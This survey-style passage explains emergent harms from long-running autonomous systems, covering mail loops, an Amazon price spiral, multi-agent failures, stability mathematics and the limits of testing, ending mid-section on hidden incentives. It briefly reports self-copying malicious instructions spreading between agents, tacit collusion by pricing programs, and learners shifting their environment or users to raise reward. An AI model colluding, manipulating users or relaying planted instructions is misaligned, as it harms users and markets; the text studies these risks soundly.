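# Unintended harms from autonomous systems that run for a long time among changing people and machines

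## What these harms are and how they arise

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that sense their surroundings, decide and act without a person approving each step. Examples include trading programs, robotaxis, software bots and AI agents. Many run for months and encounter users, rules and other machines that nobody tested them with. Some of the resulting harm is unintended, and a test of any one system would have missed it.

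Out-of-office email replies are a small, familiar example. In *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, Lewis (2004) described how one of his users would turn on an automatic reply and then email a colleague who had done the same. The two programs then answered each other endlessly, though both were working as intended. Loops on a mailing list are worse, according to Newcastle University's help page *Mail loop detection*, because every subscriber receives the messages.

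### Loops, bounds and agents

Two programs that answer messages automatically can end up replying to each other over and over, even though each sends only one polite reply to any single message. A harm like this is emergent, meaning that it comes from interaction among the parts and doesn't appear when any part is tested alone. It arises through a feedback loop, in which a system's output passes through others and returns to it as input.

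Two automatic email responders that each send one reply per message keep up a steady flow of mail, but some loops grow. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard, also covers "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one incoming message triggers several outgoing ones and each of those triggers the same bug again. If every message produces two more, the tenth round contains 1,024 messages and the twentieth more than a million.

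The possible fixes differ in how much they assume about the other program. Lewis wanted his server to check whether the sender also had an automatic reply switched on and, if so, not to reply. That works for mailboxes the server has on record. Moore asked that responders label their automatic messages and not answer labelled ones, which works if the other program applies the label. He also recommended that an out-of-office program send the same reply to the same sender no more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. If only the colleague's program follows this last rule, it answers the first message, the other program answers back, and the exchange stops after two automatic messages. The rule requires little of the other program beyond keeping the same address.

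A bound limits how much harm a system can do, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has proposed similar limits for AI agents.

An agent is an autonomous system seen as one actor among others. Its owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it. Agency comes in degrees, and Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise it:

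- underspecification, where the operator sets a goal but leaves the method open
- directness of impact, where no person stands between the system's actions and the world
- goal-directedness, where the system behaves as if someone had built it to reach a measurable objective
- long-term planning, where its decisions depend on one another over time

They distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator and affect only the product in front of it. The out-of-office program scores high on directness and close to zero on the other measures of agency, yet it still caused trouble. So emergent harm does not require much agency, but more agency widens the range of actions the designer never listed.

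### How a language-model agent works

The agents that have attracted the most attention since 2023 make decisions using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes three components of these agents. The model plans, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A further layer, the scaffold, supplies tools such as a web browser, access to files and a memory.

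These systems run in a repeated loop of planning, acting and observing. For example, if an agent's task is to rebook a meeting, the model writes a plan and a request to read the calendar. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request based on that result, such as an email to the other participants, and the loop continues until the task is done or something stops it. The harness can pause for a person's approval at chosen points, and an agent with fewer of these points is more autonomous.

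The model itself usually stays the same between runs, but a run can leave behind persistent state: memory, files, settings or messages that affect later runs. Agents also come to affect each other through this state without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, so two agents that never exchange a message are still linked if both edit the same document.

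Their consultations with companies in mid-2026 suggest that such accidental links matter. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, although coding tools already started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. However, productivity agents working for different employees could encounter each other in shared calendars, documents and code. These findings come from conversations with only a selection of firms.

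### Misuse, faults and mixed cases

Deliberate misuse and faults that would show up when testing one machine alone are separate subjects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system can be free of mistakes and still act in ways its designers did not foresee. They insist that people are still responsible in such cases.

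Real cases mix the three. An attacker can forge a return address so that someone else's email responder floods a victim's mailbox, and Moore lists precautions against this alongside those against innocent loops. Among language-model agents, Reid and colleagues describe malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent's messages into the next. The attacker writes only the first message, and the agents then spread the instructions through their ordinary traffic.

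The line between these harms and ordinary faults also shifts as people learn. An automatic responder that answers every message passes its tests if nobody has specified a limit on repeated replies. Once someone specifies that limit, testers can check a single responder for it, and its absence becomes an ordinary defect. Calling a harm invisible to single-system tests therefore means that the tests people had reason to run at the time would not have revealed it.

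### Four routes to harm

These harms can arise because exposure, the number of occasions on which a system could cause harm, grows with running time and the number of copies. A fault that occurs once in a million actions will almost certainly not appear in a trial of a thousand. A program that acts ten times a second takes a million actions in about 28 hours, and a hundred copies together do so in under 17 minutes. Reid and colleagues point out that copies started from one specification share its flaws, so they can all fail in the same way at once.

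Harm can also arise when the users, rules, machines or agents around a system come to differ from those its designer had in mind. An out-of-office program that worked well on Monday can start a reply loop on Tuesday because someone else went on holiday. Systems that learn from data are particularly vulnerable because they can perform poorly in conditions unlike their training. Hammond and colleagues identify the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of such changes, and note that designers who consider one agent at a time often ignore them.

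Harm can also arise from changes in the system itself. A mistaken note that an agent saves in March is still part of its input in June. An agent may also gain tools or channels while running that nobody considered when approving it. Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour that nobody decided on. The word also covers behaviour that stays the same but gradually stops suiting its surroundings as they change, so drift can come from changes in the system or in its environment.

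Finally, systems react to one another. The two programs in the mail loop do this by exchanging messages, but systems can also do it without communicating. If many agents respond to the same signal, they may all buy, sell or withdraw at once, and the surge can destabilise the market or service they depend on.

Long operation means running for days to years without being restarted from a known state or fully re-checked. It makes all four routes more likely and lets them combine. For example, a rare error enters the system's memory, the memory changes its behaviour, and other agents respond to the change.

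### Machines that outrun correction

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning about control over such machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine may act faster than people can understand it, so that their criticism comes too late to matter.

He argued that an off switch is not enough, because with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Human control is itself a feedback process, in which a person has to learn what the machine is doing before deciding to stop it. He compared an operator without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal of his body's position.

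Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had plenty of time to switch the factory off, so the problem was mainly his lack of information rather than speed. Wiener allowed for such cases, since he thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

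The two situations call for different remedies. In the 2010 Flash Crash, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. That left little time for deliberation, so a stop has to be automatic to be useful in such a case. For a mail loop, having a person read the server's log once a day would be enough.

Chan and colleagues describe even slower harms, delayed and systemic, that build up from actions too small to alarm anyone. Their example is a single rent-setting program that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They are right to be cautious about this claim, since rents rise for many reasons.

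Wiener's evidence was mostly analogy and fable. His one working example was checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. These programs changed under observation, in a game, and did no harm, so the argument about control rests on its logic rather than on any measured accident.

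### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Where several agents are involved, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents are after and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In a small experiment in the paper, the researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while the same models without the special training failed twice. Each specialised model was following a good rule. Because the researchers built in the clash, the result shows how miscoordination can arise but not how often it would happen on a road.

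Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It includes any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The standard worry is pricing programs, which may learn, without instruction from their developers, that keeping prices high is profitable. It is hard to say what "intent" would mean for such a program.

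As AI improves, agents that share a goal will probably communicate better and so miscoordinate less. Conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, and Hammond and colleagues think that greater capability may make the outcomes worse.

The mail loop doesn't fit comfortably under any of the three headings, however, because out-of-office programs have no real goals. The paper recognises that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability and covers them in a separate list of risk factors, which includes feedback loops. Its three headings classify what went wrong between agents. Each kind of failure could arise through any of the four routes, which describe how things went wrong.

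### The kinds of evidence

Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Evidence about interaction therefore comes from several other sources, which have different weaknesses.

Theory can prove that a harm is possible under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical studies of bots and pricing programs cover many real deployments, but it is hard to separate the program's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. Accident investigators can reconstruct a chain of events step by step, though usually only for the few accidents serious enough to justify the expense. Simulations let researchers change one thing and rerun the whole history, but in surroundings they invented. Live trials take place in real surroundings but include few systems. Incident reports establish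 that something happened, and are often written by the company whose system was responsible.

Finding no harm in any one of these is weak evidence of safety. Chan and colleagues argue that small studies and simulations will almost certainly miss some of what happens in wide deployment, and that failing to observe harm in them should not count as a finding that there is none. A harm that does appear in a small study is worth looking for in practice, but the study does not show how common it is.

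Lewis shows that loops happened on one server in 2004, and Moore mentions "occasional incidences" across the internet. A simulation could show how fast a loop grows once it has started. Even combined, these sources don't show what share of out-of-office programs ever looped, because none of them counted the programs that ran without looping.

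## Theory: how interaction produces harm that no part shows alone

### A price loop between two booksellers

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices of both new copies and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

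Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Suppose that bordeebook starts at $100. Profnath moves to $99.83, and bordeebook then moves to $126.84. Each full round multiplies the price by the product of the two numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds bordeebook therefore charges 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars. The price passes $1,000 in the tenth round, $1 million in the 39th and $23 million in the 52nd. At one round a day, it passes $23 million in less than eight weeks.

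On Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same factor give about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Eisen assumed that someone had noticed the high prices.

Neither rule looks dangerous on its own. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. When the two programs respond to each other, prices rise without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If both sellers had used profnath's multiplier, the product would have been about 0.9966 and prices would have halved roughly every 204 rounds.

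Eisen never saw either program, so his account of the sellers' motives is a guess. He suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and added 27% to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if an order came in. The harm was slight, and Eisen mentions no buyer. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), a week after the peak bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

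Eisen pointed out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A limit in either one would have stopped the spiral. If bordeebook had capped its price at $1,000, profnath's price would have stopped at $998.30, and neither seller would have needed to know the other's rule. Eisen thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only such spiral, but one case can't show how common they are. That would take statistical studies of pricing programs.

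### Local goals and the global goal

Unlike the two booksellers, the robots in a company's warehouse serve a shared aim, but the company still has to break that aim into instructions for each robot. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces emergent harm to this step. The paper calls what the designer wants from the whole system the global specification. Each agent receives only a local specification, such as a set of rewards and a limited view of its surroundings. The paper defines emergence as behaviour that satisfies all the local specifications together but violates the global one.

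On their account, designers usually approximate twice. They first split the global specification into local ones, then build or train an agent that meets its local specification most of the time. Ordinary testing of a single agent can catch errors in the second step but not in the first, because the agent still meets its local specification.

To demonstrate this, the researchers built two small grid worlds in which two agents moved one square at a time. Each agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. Some agents planned their routes in advance and others learned by trial and error, but the researchers prepared each one without reference to its partner. They compare this setup to a factory that buys machines from different vendors.

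In one world, two agents had to collect five coins as quickly as possible. Both headed for the same coin, and the one that started closer got there first. It then collected the other four while its partner trailed behind and got nothing. The job took 20 steps. The researchers then placed between 2 and 12 coins at random in 20 new layouts, and both kinds of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of them.

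The other world had two rooms joined by a door, and each agent had to reach a target in the opposite room. Because both started at the same distance from the door, they arrived together and blocked each other, though either would have got through alone. Neither had reached its target when the program ended the run after 30 steps.

The repairs were small. For the planning agents in the coin world, the researchers penalised steps slightly more in some rows than in others, which broke the tie and sent one agent towards a different coin. For the learning agents, they increased the estimated distance to any coin whose path ran through the other agent. Across the random layouts, these changes saved at least four steps on average. At the door, a forced detour let the learning agents finish in 13 steps on average, and a distorted cost map let the planning agents finish in 16.8.

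These results show that the gap between local and global goals is enough to cause failure, even with simple agents and clear instructions. The researchers chose the worlds to display the problem, so the 15 in 20 figure does not estimate how often it happens elsewhere. They also made the repairs after watching the agents fail. A designer who had never seen the deadlock would have had little reason to distort the cost map. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are simple and that in practice nobody may know the global specification accurately. The booksellers' programs had no global specification, because nobody was responsible for both.

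### Size, connections and stability

For two booksellers, a single multiplication shows whether the loop grows. In a larger system, a disturbance can return to its starting point by many routes, and multiplying along each one quickly becomes impractical. The theoretical ecologist Robert May found a shortcut in 1972 while studying whether ecosystems with more species are more stable. His mathematics also applies to other systems.

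Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates the argument. Take n parts, each of which returns to its resting value after a small disturbance if left alone, and set the speed of that return to 1. Now connect the parts at random. The connectance C is the share of possible connections that exist. The interaction strength σ is the typical size of one part's effect on another, and positive and negative effects are equally likely. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

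σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. In an unstable system, a small disturbance grows instead of dying out.

Roughly, the square root arises because influences with random signs partly cancel. Each part receives about nC influences from the others, and their sum has a typical size of σ√(nC). The system remains stable as long as this sum is weaker than the part's own tendency to return to rest.

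Suppose that σ is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With 10 parts, the left side is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, and the system is stable. With 20 parts, it is 0.5 × √6, or about 1.22, and the system is unstable. The kind of part and the typical strength of a connection are the same in both systems. An engineer who examined any one of the 20 parts in isolation would find that it recovers from disturbances.

The formula is exact only for very large systems. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) compared it with simulations and found that it can set the limit on stable size too low for small systems. In one set of runs, the formula gave a limit of about 19 parts, but random systems with up to 26 parts were stable at least half the time.

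A bigger problem is the assumption that connections are random. In real systems, the effect of A on B is often related to the effect of B on A. More rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits. Similarly, a longer queue of jobs makes a program start more workers, and more workers shorten the queue. Allesina and Tang showed that systems with these opposing pairs can be much larger and still be stable. With σ at 0.5 and C at 0.1, the stability limit is 40 parts for a random network and 304 for a network of opposing pairs.

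If each pair in a network instead either helps both of its members or harms both, the limit falls to 15. The network is even less stable if every effect is positive, as when each program's purchases encourage all the others to buy. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives the stability condition for that case as σ(n − 1)C√(2/π) < 1, in which the number of parts is no longer under a square root. For the system of 10 parts above, the left side is now about 1.08, so the system becomes unstable. This matters for AI agents because copies of one program tend to respond identically to a signal.

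Dividing a system into separate groups can make it more stable. May compared systems of 12 parts with the same number of connections. Almost none were stable when the connections were spread over the whole system, but 35% were when the connections joined parts only within three separate groups of four. Realistic structure doesn't always improve stability, however. When Allesina and Tang arranged opposing pairs into patterns resembling real food webs, the largest stable system in one set of simulations fell from 745 species to 649 or 295, depending on the pattern.

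Thorne responds to May by checking the particular system at hand instead of a random ensemble. His simplest check separates each pair's effects into a balanced exchange and a leftover imbalance. If A raises B by 0.5 and B lowers A by 0.5, the imbalance is zero and the pair adds nothing to the growth of a disturbance. If each raises the other by 0.5, the imbalance is 0.5. The system can be unstable only if the combined imbalances overcome the weakest part's tendency to return to rest. Thorne's method also gives a minimum speed of recovery, which a yes-or-no answer on stability would not.

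This method improves on May's because it explains why some large systems are stable. However, it requires knowing the strength of every connection, including accidental ones, such as shared calendars, that may never have been listed. Both methods also assume small disturbances around a fixed resting point, which programs that keep learning from each other may not have.

### Why learners are hard to predict

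Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found that even perfectly rational players sometimes can't forecast each other's behavior. This matters because such forecasts could let agents avoid some of these problems.

A forecast of someone's behavior can fail because the forecaster acts on it. In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Anna learns from past rounds that Ben shows heads 60% of the time. Her best response is to show heads every time. Ben notices and switches to tails, so Anna's forecast is now wrong.

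Foster and Young proved that in some games this loop never settles. For a positive fraction of the time, a player's forecast of the next move remains substantially wrong. The result holds for any learning rule if the players are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs and learn only by watching each other's actions. Young's later article *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls this an "uncertainty principle" and adds that repeating the game endlessly does not help.

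Some prediction is still possible under these conditions. When owners publish their agents' rules, others can use those rules as well as past actions to predict what the agents will do. Many programs are also far from perfectly rational, which can make them easier to forecast. The booksellers' price loop was entirely predictable to anyone who watched it, and Eisen could predict the next prices to five significant digits, but for weeks the sellers apparently didn't watch. Unpredictability is therefore not necessary for emergent harm. It isn't sufficient either, since Anna and Ben can keep surprising each other without hurting anyone.

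Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer studied a more realistic kind of learner in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013). They randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves. The players favoured moves that had worked well and gradually forgot old results. In some games play settled on a single outcome, and in others it settled on one of a great many, depending on where it started. In a large share of the remaining cases play became chaotic, meaning that two histories that began almost identically soon became very different. Chaos was typical when the players had long memories and one player's gain tended to be the other's loss.

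In the chaotic games, payoffs went through quiet stretches broken by bursts of rapid change. A trial run during a quiet stretch would therefore give a false picture of what comes later. This result covers random games and one family of learning rules. It makes chaos plausible among learning agents, but finding out whether real trading programs fall in the chaotic range would require measuring their payoffs and memories.

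In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras studied a standard idealised learning process in which players shift towards moves that do better than their current average. They proved that, with suitable payoffs, this process can simulate any computer program. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no method can decide, for every game, whether the learning agents will ever reach a given state, such as a harmful one.

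The theorem rules out a single procedure that can determine, for every group of learners, whether the group will stay safe forever. It covers all games, including ones constructed to behave like computers, so a particular pair of agents may still be easy to analyse. Questions about a fixed period are also easier, because a researcher with a good model of both agents can simulate the next thousand steps and check the result.

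### What averages can promise

A good reply to these results is that "no-regret" learners, the kind referred to in the title of Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras's paper, come with a guarantee even when their path is impossible to forecast.

Regret is the difference between what an agent lost and what it would have lost by choosing the single best action every time. Suppose an agent has N actions and loses between 0 and 1 each round. A well-known method keeps a weight for each action, lowers the weights of actions that do badly, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, without forecasting what other agents will do. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), whatever the other agents do. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. After a million rounds, it is about 0.001 per round.

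Game theorists have used this to prove a limit on the whole group's average loss in some games, including models of traffic in which each road's delay rises in proportion to its load. So some guarantees can hold even when behavior is chaotic.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the harm. It may be enough for a delivery company that cares about its average journey time over a year. But a total regret of 107 allows about a hundred consecutive rounds of maximum loss if the rest go well. If one such round bankrupts the owner or injures somebody, a good average does not make up for it. Similarly, a reasonable average price does not rule out a price of $23 million on 18 April.

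Regret also takes the other agents' behaviour as given. If cancelling is free and the others overbook, none of the AI assistants that book every restaurant in town would have done better by booking a single table. Each therefore has zero regret, even though the result is poor for everyone.

A limit on each single action avoids the first problem. It says nothing about averages, but it holds on the worst day.

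### Can a catalogue of patterns predict anything?

None of the mathematics above gives a designer a list of things to look for. Researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute, have tried to supply one. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, name 17 risks in seven categories, drawn from published studies, worked examples and two scenarios of their own about a power grid and a welfare system. Within the scenarios they describe five recurring patterns:

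- herding, where agents copy each other's reactions to a signal
- tacit (unspoken) collusion among pricing programs
- chaotic markets, where trend-followers, agents that bet against trends and manipulative agents interact
- emergent communication, where agents develop signals that their designers did not plan
- implicit social scoring, where agencies' programs pass on and reinforce each other's judgements of a person

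In the herding example, a favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, and programs that follow trends buy as well. The trade press then reports the rise, and programs that read the news treat the reports as a new signal to buy.

The welfare example unfolds more slowly. One program labels an applicant high-risk, and other agencies' programs treat the label as fact. Extra checks in the same neighbourhood find more irregularities, which seem to justify the label. Some people stop applying for benefits to avoid the trouble, and the system counts the drop in applications as a drop in need. Darius and colleagues base this on real cases, including SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, but the full chain is a projection that they did not simulate.

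The patterns can be sorted by type of feedback, using a classification by the physicist Jochen Fromm. A mixture of reinforcing and dampening feedback tends to stabilize, purely reinforcing feedback tends to escalate, and many feedback loops at once can do either. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes the grouping as a way to reason about risk before specific failures appear.

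This kind of prediction is modest. Darius and colleagues write that the effect can't be predicted from the interaction structure alone, although the type of feedback indicates what form to expect. They add that their diagrams of agents and arrows offer "a syntax but not semantics".

A diagram of the two booksellers, each setting its price from the other's, doesn't show whether their prices will rise or fall. It looks the same whether the product of their price multipliers is 1.268, which makes prices grow exponentially, or 0.997, which makes them slowly fall. If the product is exactly 1, prices stay where they are.

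The categories don't always identify the cause either. Darius and colleagues classify the case of the agents that chased each other's coins as inadequate communication. Better communication might well have helped, but Altmann and colleagues fixed the planning agents' behavior without any messages between them, by changing the penalty for each step.

The catalogue is still useful as a checklist. A grid operator who reads about herding may think to ask how many of its trading programs use the same weather forecast. Predicting harm requires measuring how strongly each agent responds to the others. Eisen measured this for two sellers by reloading a public web page. It would be much harder for agents with private rules that change as they learn.

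## Theory: what long operation adds and how far testing can reach

### How small risks add up

An agent that interacts with nobody still becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. Suppose that each action fails with probability p. The chance that one action goes well is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

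1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each action and acts 1,000 times a day, its chance of failing at least once is about 1% after a day, 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year, even though the agent hasn't changed. With a hundred copies running, the chance that at least one fails reaches 97% in under four days.

Butler and Finelli applied this formula to aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common requirement was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. To meet it, a flight-control program that handles about 10 inputs a second could fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion (a million billion).

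### What a clean test record proves

An owner would like to know an agent's failure rate, p, before deploying it. If the agent passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting the probability of passing all n tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p, which gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

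If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 actions a day, that rate would mean an average of one failure a day. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that it is. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is as many actions as one copy of the system performs in 300 days.

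Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

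That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing works much better for more frequent harms. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those. A large commercial fleet collects miles faster than a test fleet, but it exposes the public to the risk while the data is being collected.

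For the aircraft requirement, Butler and Finelli calculated that a single test copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. They would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds that it will last another billion.

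A 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions that give some confidence before it drives. It proposes asking how much test driving adds to that confidence. This is a fair point, but the earlier confidence also needs a basis. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the tester can test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe that the system meets the goal before testing starts.

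The limits are also less severe for slow systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Even by Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing to show that it meets the aircraft standard, if a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second. An agent that approves one large payment a day might be testable this way if its inputs are easy to reproduce.

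### Copies that fail together

These calculations assume independent failures, which is a poor assumption for thousands of copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given occasion. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1%, and ten will almost never fail at once. If they all receive the same input and respond identically, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 100,000, but if one copy fails, all 1,000 do.

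The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Correlation makes failures occur on fewer occasions but in larger groups, so the accumulation formula overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how many copies can fail at once. An owner whose copies serve unrelated customers may need only the average, but the operator of a payment network that can absorb ten failing agents but not a thousand also needs to know how many could fail together. Real copies usually fall between the two cases because their inputs and memories differ.

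Even programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Copies of one model face the same hard inputs and also have the same weaknesses.

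This weakens a common safeguard, which is to run several programs on the same job and take the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, the vote would fail about 3 times in a trillion. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote fails once in a million and the extra programs add no protection. Testing may not reveal which case applies. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a tester could watch for 100 years and probably see none.

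Test results also provide less evidence when systems share a model. Running the same three tests on 1,000 identical copies produces 3,000 results but little more evidence than running them on one copy.

### When the failure rate changes

The formula also assumes that p stays constant. If it varies, the chance of at least one failure is approximately 1 − e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of the failure probabilities of all the actions. If a new tax rule raises the example agent's failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, each day under the new rule adds as much to s as 100 days under the old one. A clean record from before the change is almost no help in predicting failures after it.

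Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of US workshops, concluded that assurance is "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all".

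Changes inside the system can also alter the rate. For example, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated unused code in 2012, and researchers have measured gradual drift in simulated populations of language-model agents.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes the system itself changes its surroundings. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), later scholars replied that a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

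Suppose a road would have a 60-minute delay with no forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes is then correct, because it cuts the delay by 20 minutes, from 60 to 40. A program that always forecasts the last delay it observed might start by forecasting 60 minutes and then observe delays of 30, 45 and 37.5 minutes, which approach 40.

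Suppose that drivers react more strongly and each forecast minute cuts the delay by 1.5 minutes. The correct forecast is then 24 minutes. If the program starts at 22, it observes delays of 27, 19.5 and 30.75 minutes, and the swings keep growing. An accurate forecast exists in both cases, but learning from the latest data leads to it only in the first.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in 2020 and named it performative prediction. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source, but in their framework the data depend on the deployed model. Each retrained model therefore learns from data that its predecessor helped to shape. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) note that because the framework allows people to respond to a model in almost any way, existing methods for finding the best model to deploy rely on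 strong assumptions about that response.

The danger is easy to miss during long operation because retraining looks like good maintenance. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns of "performative bias" in programs that prompt people to act, such as those that monitor patients in intensive care. For example, an alarm may lead doctors to treat a patient, who then recovers. If the hospital retrains the program on that outcome without recording the treatment properly, the program may learn that the warning signs were harmless and raise fewer alarms for similar patients.

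Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast of a 40-minute drive may be correct even though drivers would have preferred the traffic to be spread differently.

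### Hidden incentives to change the environment

A news recommender that aims to predict clicks can improve by learning what its users like. It can also improve if its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning programs take the second route. They call an incentive hidden if the program does not act on it. They worry that a change in the training method can lead the program to start acting on the incentive, even if the stated goal stays the same.

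In one test, an agent chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round but raised it by one point in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected. Cooperation is harmless in this game, and represents any action that gives up some performance now to make the environment more rewarding later.

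Agents with a standard learning method behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate had collected more points, so selection spread cooperation, which was the unintended behavior. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more likely. Agents trained with a different method, Q-learning, could also fail without selection between learners, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

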